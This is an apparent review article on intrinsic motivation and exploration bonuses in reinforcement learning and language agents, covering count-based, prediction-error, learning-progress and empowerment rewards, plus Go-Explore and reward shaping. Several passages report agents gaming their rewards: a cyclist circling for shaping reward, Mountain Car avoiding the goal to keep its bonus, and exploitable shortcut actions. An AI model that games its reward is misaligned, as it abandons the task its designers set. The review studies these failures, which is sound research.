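# Intrinsic motivation and self-chosen goals in language agents doing open-ended research and creative work

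## What does it mean for an agent to motivate itself?

Intrinsic motivation is the tendency to do something for its own sake rather than for a reward. Psychologists introduced the term around 1950 to explain why monkeys play with puzzles, and computer scientists later applied it to programs that learn. The idea has returned with language models, which people now ask to do research or write fiction with little instruction beyond finding something interesting. A model given such a task gets no score while it works, or gets one too late to use, so it needs some other source of direction.

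### Agents, rewards and language models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. An agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor a little below 1. (At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps later adds about 0.37.) The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. To do so, it has to divide its time between exploitation, doing what it already knows earns reward, and exploration, acting to find out what else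 is possible.

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and often a memory, so it can act, see the result and act again. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a simple example from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The model plans in words, writes code, reads the code's output and repeats. A buffer holds everything from the current run, and the agent can save notes for later runs in a file. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and loop. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text it reads is the observation and the text it writes is the action.

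Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. While an agent works, the weights usually stay fixed and only the context changes. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) describes the model in this state as a fixed map from context to a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An agent that has just read an error message behaves differently afterwards, but if the scaffold deletes the message, the agent goes back to behaving as it did before. The paper calls such changes through context interaction-level exploration, and contrasts them with model-level adaptation, in which the system's predictions about its environment improve through an update to whatever produces them. It leaves open whether computation inside the context could bring about some of the same improvement. A reward can therefore change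 the weights during training, but while the agent works it has an effect only if the scaffold shows it to the model or uses it to pick among the model's attempts.

### Why chance does not find a rare reward

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so a random try has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of succeeding. An agent that makes that many independent random tries still has a 37 percent chance of never earning a reward. Until it earns one, it has nothing to learn from, because every try has scored zero. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

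A standard test called Deep Sea poses this puzzle. The agent starts in the top left cell of a grid and drops one row per step while moving left or right. The treasure is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right at every step. In the version that *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes, each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so until the agent finds the treasure, it learns to go left. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the expected number of episodes for random dithering at 2ᴺ on a grid of N rows. An algorithm in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) needs at most N, because each episode teaches it how to move right from at least one more cell on the diagonal. For 20 rows, it averages about ten episodes. The reward is equally rare for both agents, so the difference comes entirely from how they explore.

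Training makes a language model more likely to choose some steps than others. If it has a 90 percent chance of taking the right step each time, it gets through 20 steps about once in eight tries. If training makes five of those right steps unlikely, at 10 percent each, it succeeds about once in 486,000 tries. Original research presumably requires many such unlikely steps.

In Deep Sea, the agent at least learns at the end whether it succeeded. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes two ways in which research may lack such feedback. The feedback may be late and expensive. Testing a biological hypothesis can take months of experiments, and testing a drug candidate can take years of trials, which is too slow for learning by trial and error. Or there may be no criterion yet. When people introduced concepts such as entropy and the gene, no existing metric showed their worth,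 which became clear through the theories and experiments they made possible. In creative work, two competent readers can also disagree about whether a story is good, and collecting both opinions doesn't tell an agent which way to revise.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a score from outside the agent for doing what the designer wants, such as a point for each test a program passes. An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own experience, for instance from how new or surprising an observation was, whatever the task. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* similarly describes intrinsic reward in the engineering sense as a signal that depends on the states, actions or events the agent meets and needs no advance knowledge of the particular task.

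The psychological sense is older and stricter. Clark Hull's theory, dominant in the 1940s, traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, or to things an animal had learned to associate with relieving them. It had trouble explaining why Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward, or why hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces when they could have eaten. Learned association was a poor explanation, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, because a learned reward loses its effect unless it is still paired with something like food, while the chance to explore remains rewarding without such pairing. Daniel Berlyne linked this behaviour to the novelty, complexity and surprise of what the animal encounters, and Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014) take the phrase "for their own sake" from him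 in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later based intrinsic motivation in people on needs for competence and for autonomy, meaning an experience of volition. As *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes, their account had to cover experiments in which choice and praise increased people's interest in a task, while deadlines and surveillance generally reduced it.

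A program has an intrinsic reward in the engineering sense once someone gives it a bonus for novelty. That bonus doesn't establish whether the program experiences anything like volition.

Even in engineering, it is hard to draw an exact line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. All of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those for food, so the two kinds can't be separated by where they arise. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, propose a formal test in which a reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. Their simplest example is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. An action that the agent takes half the time earns 0.69 and one that it takes once in a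 hundred times earns 4.6, so the reward for an action shrinks as the action becomes a habit. A bonus for rarely visited places fits the test less neatly, because it depends on where the agent has been and only indirectly on its policy.

### Curiosity as a designer's tool

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask why a designer would reward an agent for something other than what the designer wants. They separate two things that most designers merge: fitness, the measure by which the designer judges the agent's whole life, and the reward from which the agent learns. The best reward is the one whose learner scores highest on fitness, averaged over the environments it may face. Fitness is itself one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than fitness, and it may do better.

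In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a bird ate far more worms when it was rewarded mainly for exploring than when it was rewarded only for eating. The bird lives on a small grid with three corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them, invisible until the bird stands on it. Once eaten, the worm reappears at one of the other two ends. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans as if what it senses now were all there is to know, so its model keeps predicting food where food used to be. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average, compared with 60.5 when it moved at random. With the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, it ate 408.7. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to making moves that the bird had not made recently from the same place. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ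 in degree, by how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

The extra reward helps because the bird is limited. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) extends this point to all real agents. They are short of computation, memory or data, and a well-chosen intrinsic reward makes up for some of that. But an intrinsic reward can also hurt task performance, which is all that the designer measures. As *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) notes, the policy that maximises the sum of both rewards need not maximise the extrinsic reward.

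*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used a search algorithm to tune a reward for four generic events in small grid worlds: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The reward worked like the relief of a need that builds up again. On a task not used in the search, agents with the tuned reward learned better than agents with the task reward alone. However, they solved it in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents with a reward that Metoyer had tied by hand to the right key and door solved it in all 20. When Metoyer added an action that set all the needs to zero, average success over training on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no intrinsic reward. The search had found a reward that served the designer's goal in worlds without that shortcut, but had not tested whether the reward did more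 than that.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse Singh, Lewis and Barto's ordering for animals. In their view, an animal's ultimate goal is a single intrinsic objective, such as keeping open the widest range of future actions and states, and food is a means to it because a starved animal has no further options. Their simulated four-legged creature learned to walk, jump and turn under that objective, but when rewarded for speed to the right, it learned only to run to the right. This may well be the right way to think about animals, but someone who commissions research from a language agent wants the research, so Singh, Lewis and Barto's ordering fits that case better.

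### Three degrees of self-direction

Agents described as "self-directed" differ widely in what they decide for themselves. In the least demanding case, the agent chooses its actions but is given its goal. For example, when a user asked the agent of Nachkov and colleagues which prompt template it used, the agent chose to list the files in its directory, open the main program and trace the template from there.

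An agent can also choose its goals under a fixed criterion. Baldassarre and colleagues describe systems that choose which of several motor skills to practise. The signals that worked best for this measured improvement in the skill, which is a form of learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills get better. If success at reaching a cup has risen from 20 to 35 percent over the last hundred attempts, while success at pushing a block has stayed at 90 percent, the system practises reaching the cup. It does so without being told to practise that skill, but its designers chose improvement as the criterion.

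In the most demanding case, the agent changes the criterion itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts an agent that chooses within an established repertoire with one that can alter the variables and constraints that define what will be relevant to it. The introduction of entropy is a human example, since it changed what physicists counted as an explanation. A language agent would do the equivalent by rewriting the instructions it uses to rank possible tasks. Nachkov and colleagues' agent had the file tools to do so, as it ran in the directory that held its own code, but it did not recognise the code as its own. Some definitions include both changing the criterion and generating goals under a fixed one. Amayuelas and colleagues reserve the name "open-ended curious agent" for a system that, among other things, originates what it investigates, and they count both proposing a problem domain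 and proposing a new fitness function. Only replacing the fitness function necessarily changes the criterion, since an agent could propose new domains and still rank them all by learning progress.

An agent that replaces its criterion must prefer the new one by some standard, and asking where that standard came from starts a regress. Moreno-Bote and colleagues stop the regress with one immutable objective. Nachkov and colleagues accept that no system is absolutely open-ended, since its architecture and prompt always constrain it. In both cases, the agent changes its criterion only relative to something that stays fixed.

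The skill-practising system's goals are its own in the sense that nobody outside named them and they depend on its own record, so two copies with different histories would practise different skills. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) settle for roughly this sense in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. They equate autonomy with being autotelic, which means setting one's own goals and learning to reach them from one's own signals. They argue that an agent that decided everything free of outside constraint would be useless and perhaps dangerous, whereas people can still influence an autotelic agent through the goals it can represent and the way it samples among them. The criterion the system uses to choose its goals, however, belongs to whoever wrote it. That cannot disqualify the goals altogether, because it would also disqualify a child's, since evolution presumably gave children their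 taste for play.

Even the modest sense needs checking in language agents. When left to choose its own tasks, Nachkov and colleagues' agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs to detect square numbers, all common exercises in training data. When it failed to record a finished task, it would set itself the same one again, and its tasks varied most across runs when it stored each one together with the action it took and the outcome. So its notes influenced which exercise came next, but the kind of exercise came from the training data. The agent used a four-billion-parameter model from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

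### Open-endedness, and who is watching

People often describe self-directed work as open-ended, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the word a definition. A system is open-ended to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so that something more surprising always lies ahead. It is learnable if seeing more always helps: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. (They also suggest a looser version, in which it need only be improbable that more history makes prediction worse.)

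Random noise does not stay both surprising and learnable. Someone watching static on a television soon learns the distribution of the dots and is no longer surprised, even though the individual dots remain unpredictable. Constantly switching to arbitrary new channels would bring the surprise back, but the observer could no longer learn, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

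Hughes and colleagues imagine a person who reads increasingly difficult articles from a snapshot of Wikipedia. For a long time this counts as open-ended, because new articles surprise the reader and earlier ones help the reader understand them. Then the reader's memory fills up, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is finds the chain rule harder than before. Perfect memory only postpones the end, since a finite collection has a most surprising article and no later article can exceed it. The encyclopedia is therefore open-ended only up to a horizon. By the same reasoning, they argue that models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset. They allow that a model could be an exception if it recombined ideas in its context and had some external check on whether the results were valid. A language agent that runs experiments is at least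 a candidate for this exception.

The definition applies to an agent's output, regardless of who set the goal. The successive policies of AlphaGo, the Go program, count as open-ended to human players, even though the program had a single goal that people chose for it. The agent that wrote programs to check for square numbers chose its own tasks, but its output soon stopped being surprising.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that output can stay novel and learnable while the agent gets no better at anything. They instead consider how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. Their setting is the bandit, a repeated choice among options whose rewards the agent does not know. With eight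 options, three bits are enough to identify the best one, so the problem cannot be open-ended. In the environment they construct to meet their definition, each action can switch on any finite set of components from an infinite supply. Most components reduce the reward on average, so the agent gains only by finding out which ones increase it, and there are always more to try.

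## Which intrinsic rewards has reinforcement learning devised, and how do they fail?

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment in which there is always more to try, but an agent still has to choose what to try next. Reinforcement learning usually adds a bonus to the extrinsic reward and trains the agent on the sum. The bonus may depend on how rarely the agent has visited a state, how badly it predicted what happened, how much it learned, or how much control it has. Researchers devised most of these formulas for games and robots, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) now lists intrinsic motivation among the exploration methods for training language models.

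### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about that state should. A bonus of β/N shrinks faster, and with the same β it is 0.01 at the hundredth visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that no bonus of β/N or less can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

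Counts are of little use when the agent hardly ever sees the same thing twice. In a video game, an enemy that has moved by one pixel makes a new screen, so almost every screen has a count of zero. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with an estimate from a density model, which gives each possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, these would be N̂/n̂ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where n̂ is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

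N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 2 to 3 percent, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 2.02 percent, the pseudo-count is about 98, because the model had little left to learn from that screen.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end of the trial, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but they were close to zero at the first crossing and stayed lower for the top of the screen than for the starting position.

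The bonus now depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If each observation always moved the model 1 percent of the way towards what it had just seen, N̂ could never exceed 99, and the bonus for even the most familiar screen would never fall below about a tenth of β. Perfect counts would still leave another problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that an agent that evens out its visits ends up going everywhere equally often, and its learning stagnates.

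### Rewarding failed predictions

A prediction-error bonus, which needs no counts, gives the agent more reward the further its predictions miss. The agent trains a model to predict what its actions will lead to. As the model improves, familiar situations give less reward, and the agent turns to others that it can't yet predict. Schmidhuber (1991) describes this idea, from his own earlier work, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*.

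Schmidhuber also saw that rewarding prediction error fails wherever the environment is random. For a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. If that error is the reward, the agent keeps receiving 0.25 per flip although there is nothing left to learn. A switch that always turns on a light also gives 0.25 on the first try if the agent starts with a forecast of 0.5, but this reward soon falls to zero as the forecast improves. An agent that maximises prediction error will then flip the coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent gets stuck watching static on a television.

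Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, try to remove the noise from what the agent predicts. In their example, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze can't predict where each leaf will go, and the leaves don't matter to it. So they train a network to infer from two successive observations which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with this task, so the features φ that the network learns need not include them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The bonus is (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) the actual features of the next state s′, and η a scaling factor. With this bonus as its only reward, an agent got through a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros., and what it learned there helped it explore later levels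 faster.

These features leave out noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but they may still include noise that the agent causes. If the agent holds the remote control, a change of picture is evidence that it pressed a button, so representing the picture helps the network infer the agent's action.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) separates four causes of high prediction error: too few similar examples, chance in the environment, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a prediction task with no chance in it. A target network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent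 collects, and the bonus is ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Because the same observation always has the same answer, the remaining error mostly reflects how little f̂ has trained on similar observations. The bonus for watching coin flips would soon fade, since a coin has only two faces. Static is harder because every picture is new, so the bonus falls only if training on old static carries over to new static.

To compare the two approaches, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent that predicted features of the next observation from the current observation and action, and kept everything else the same. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway no model could predict whether one more step would take the agent through. This noise affects the agent's own position, so Pathak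 and colleagues' features would probably have included it.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two weaknesses of RND: the random network needs a suitable initialisation, and the bonus disappears over time as the second network adapts. A method in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) explored more reliably by replacing the single random network with a distribution of them and regularising training so that the networks stay able to learn. Both changes mattered, so the bonus depends on how the networks are set up and trained as well as on what the agent has seen. Methods that predict future observations can still outperform RND. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains a world model to predict an older copy of its own internal features and uses the error as the bonus, and it outperformed both RND and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games that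 are hardest to explore.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

Schmidhuber addressed the problem of noise by rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their errors. If eₙ is the agent's error on some event and eₙ₊₁ is its error on the same event after one more piece of evidence, learning progress is eₙ − eₙ₊₁. When the agent assigns probability p to heads on the fair coin, its expected squared error is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². An agent that starts out 90 percent sure of heads has an expected error of 0.41, and it can receive a total reward of 0.16 by reducing that error to 0.25. After that, learning progress is zero, so the agent gets no more reward from the coin.

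Schmidhuber tested an agent of this kind in a world with 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and others deterministic. Its error in predicting the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because it concentrated on the states where its model could still improve.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan's 2007 typology, cited in *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), separates knowledge-based rewards from competence-based ones. A reward for better predictions is knowledge-based, and the robots that chose which motor skill to practise had a competence-based reward.

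A closely related reward is information gain, or Bayesian surprise, which measures how much evidence changes an observer's beliefs. If p(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before observation x and p(h|x) is its probability afterward, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(h|x) log[p(h|x)/p(h)]. If an agent starts out regarding every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, the first flip gives an information gain of 0.19, using natural logarithms. After a hundred flips, half of them heads, the next one gives only 0.005.

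Information gain is hard to calculate for a complex model, which has too many hypotheses to go through. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the model, information gain is at most 1/√N̂, so a pseudo-count bonus can stand in for it and encourages at least as much exploration. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) tests a rougher substitute based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short code. The bonus is the divergence between the distribution of codes for the current state and a fixed standard distribution. Even a well-trained autoencoder gives different states different codes, so this bonus need not vanish when the agent has nothing left to learn. In three runs of the same algorithm in a grid world with a key and a locked door, one agent came to average more than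 0.6, one between 0.2 and 0.4, and one close to zero. Three runs are too few to judge the method, but they show how much its success can depend on chance.

Schmidhuber later generalised learning progress to compression progress, which rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has observed. The description's length is the length of the model plus the length of the data once the model has encoded them. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take 1,000 bits to write out, so finding a 50-bit program that generates them earns a reward of 950 bits. A thousand coin flips almost certainly have no such program. A network could memorise the flips and reduce its error on them to zero, but it would make no compression progress because storing them would add about a thousand bits to the model's length.

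These measures solve the noisy-TV problem in principle, but they are hard to estimate. If an agent forecasts heads on the fair coin with probability 0.6, its squared error on each flip is either 0.16 or 0.36, with an average of 0.26. Learning the true probability would reduce that average by only 0.01, which is less than the typical error of about 0.014 in an average over 50 flips. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and they filtered the prediction error instead.

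Herrmann and Schmidhuber give further reasons. An agent can train a second model to predict where progress will come from, but the right predictions keep changing, because the agent may learn nothing today from something that it learned a lot from yesterday. Each training example for that model may require the agent to complete a round of learning to find out how useful one task was. When the agent learns from many examples at once, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Above all, the agent can measure progress only after doing the work, so an agent choosing among a hundred research questions would have to work on each of them to find out which one was worthwhile.

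They therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. In their mathematical model, an agent searches for ever shorter programs that produce its data, and the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three very simple computing systems agreed with the theory. This supports abandoning a line of work that has stopped producing anything, but these systems are much simpler than scientific research or writing a novel, where an important result may follow a long period without progress.

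Even a perfect measure of learning would not show whether the knowledge was useful. An agent that memorised a telephone directory could make steady learning progress for months. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in expected reward that it makes possible. By this measure, searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows down where the exit can be, while watching television may have none even if the agent learns from it. Because the definition depends on extrinsic reward, it does not help an agent that has none.

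### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states. For a single step from state s, the formula is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state, I is mutual information (how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what follows), and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions. In the open, the four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible results and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If no action makes any difference, it is zero. Static therefore adds nothing to empowerment, since it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

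However, empowerment rewards having options, whether or not the agent uses them. An agent that maximised it on this grid could walk to the middle of the room and stay there. Calculating empowerment also requires a model of what the agent's actions do, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have. The calculation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With four actions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten steps. Rewarding an agent for control is also a safety concern.

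### Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of going back

For several years, the main test of these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent with a pseudo-count bonus that learned to get through 15 of these rooms, and one run regularly scored 6,600 points. Two years later, RND averaged 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. One longer RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

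Part of RND's success came from how Burda and colleagues added up the rewards. They counted future curiosity bonuses across games, because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies avoids risky moves that might lead somewhere new. They counted extrinsic rewards only within each game, because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

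The RND agent still had trouble with long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. Two locked doors block the way to the last room, so the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier doors, which it rarely did. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent seldom managed to get into them.

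*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) attributes the limits of such agents to two problems with returning to places they have already found. The first, detachment, can happen when an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. The agent has already collected the bonuses along the path back to the middle of the west maze, so no reward leads it there again, and its network may have forgotten the way. The second, derailment, happens because agents usually explore by adding random actions to what they have learned. If reaching a place takes 100 exact steps and each step has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, the agent gets there about once in 170 tries.

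Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades, and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one place. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, explores from there, and saves any new places along with the actions that led to them. The simplest version returns by restoring a saved state of the game. The action lists it finds this way work only if the game behaves exactly as before, so a second phase trains a network on the best runs to play with some randomness in the game.

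The table compares average scores. The Go-Explore scores come from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), and the others come from Burda and colleagues. "No bonus" is a standard learning algorithm with only the extrinsic reward, and "prediction error" is the agent that got stuck between two rooms.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Go-Explore | Average human |
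|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,954 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 2,281 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,327 |

The bonuses helped greatly in some games and hardly at all in others. Go-Explore scored much higher than the other agents, but only it could restore saved games while exploring, so the scores alone don't establish that detachment and derailment held the others back.

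A test with a simulated robot arm is better evidence. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got no reward until it succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a count-based agent the same way of dividing the world into places that Go-Explore had. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, it had found no rewards. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Both agents sought out new places, so novelty alone was not enough. Go-Explore's ability to return to places it had already reached probably made the difference, although here too only one of the agents had a simulator it could rewind. Research rarely has such a simulator. An agent can reopen an old file, but it can't undo an experiment that used up its samples.

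### When a bonus changes the task

A bonus can also make the agent worse at its task. In a 1998 case described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

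F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ignore discounting for a moment, so that γ = 1. A cyclist who moves from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 4 gains 1 and loses it again on the way back, so riding in circles earns nothing. With discounting, the bonuses over a whole run add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (If the run ends, its final state has to have a potential of zero.) The total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also prove the converse: without further assumptions about the task, adding any other kind of bonus may change which policy is best.

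Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form, because they depend on the agent's whole history, not just its current state. Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem by letting the potential depend on that history. They prove that such a bonus leaves the best way of learning unchanged. If the potential also has an upper limit and never falls during training, the policy that maximises the total reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. The number of different things the agent has tried is a potential of this kind. In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. An agent with a bonus based on this potential tried more levers than an agent without a bonus, and still settled on the right one. An agent with a bonus for varying its recent choices kept switching between the right lever and the others, because switching gave a higher total reward.

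Lidayan and colleagues' experiments with Mountain Car show that a bonus the agent can't exploit may still fail to speed up learning. A car in a valley has to drive up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the other. A plain bonus for distance from the bottom helped the car climb higher at first, but it then learned to avoid the flag, since reaching it would end the bonuses. Using the current distance as a potential removed the reason to avoid the flag, but the car learned no faster than without a bonus. With the greatest distance so far, smoothed over training, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and didn't exploit the bonus.

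They suggest rewriting curiosity in the same way. One part of the bonus would reward increases in the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Static on a television can't keep raising that accuracy, so the noisy-TV problem goes away.

The guarantee is only as good as the extrinsic reward it protects. If that reward is zero whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good and there is nothing to preserve. A language agent told only to find something interesting is close to this position, so the bonus effectively defines its task.

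### People and agents in the same game

People explore well without any score, so one way to choose among these rewards is to see which ones correlate with good exploration in people. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged eight and over, and several kinds of agent in Crafter, a game like Minecraft where players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. The people played for up to 20 minutes and were told only what the buttons did. One kind of agent was rewarded for novelty at the edge of what it knew, and another for visiting varied states. For comparison, a third received an extrinsic reward for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

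Adults did better than the curious agents on every measure of exploration. Agents needed more than a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. The agent with the extrinsic reward also did better than the curious ones on most measures, and it averaged about as many achievements per game as the adults.

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s, measures how varied the player's states were. Information gain was the average increase in log(1 + N), where N is how often the player had tried a given action in a given state. Empowerment was the single-step quantity above, summed over all states. In both adults and children, entropy and empowerment rose with the number of achievements, while information gain was not significantly related to it. Entropy rose quickly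 at first and then levelled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding variety early in exploration and control later.

The data support that idea only weakly, because some of the correlation is built into the measures. The state included what the player was carrying, so anyone who made more tools automatically passed through more states. Unexplored actions counted as giving almost no control, so total empowerment also tended to rise as people tried more things. The result for information gain is no more secure. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a player could score highly on this measure by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons usually do nothing. An earlier workshop version of the study, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, did find a significant correlation with information gain.

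The researchers also recorded what the players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often voiced goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8), while asking questions showed no such link. The sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory. Children who were doing well may also have had more goals to talk about.

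## Can intrinsic rewards make a language model explore during training?

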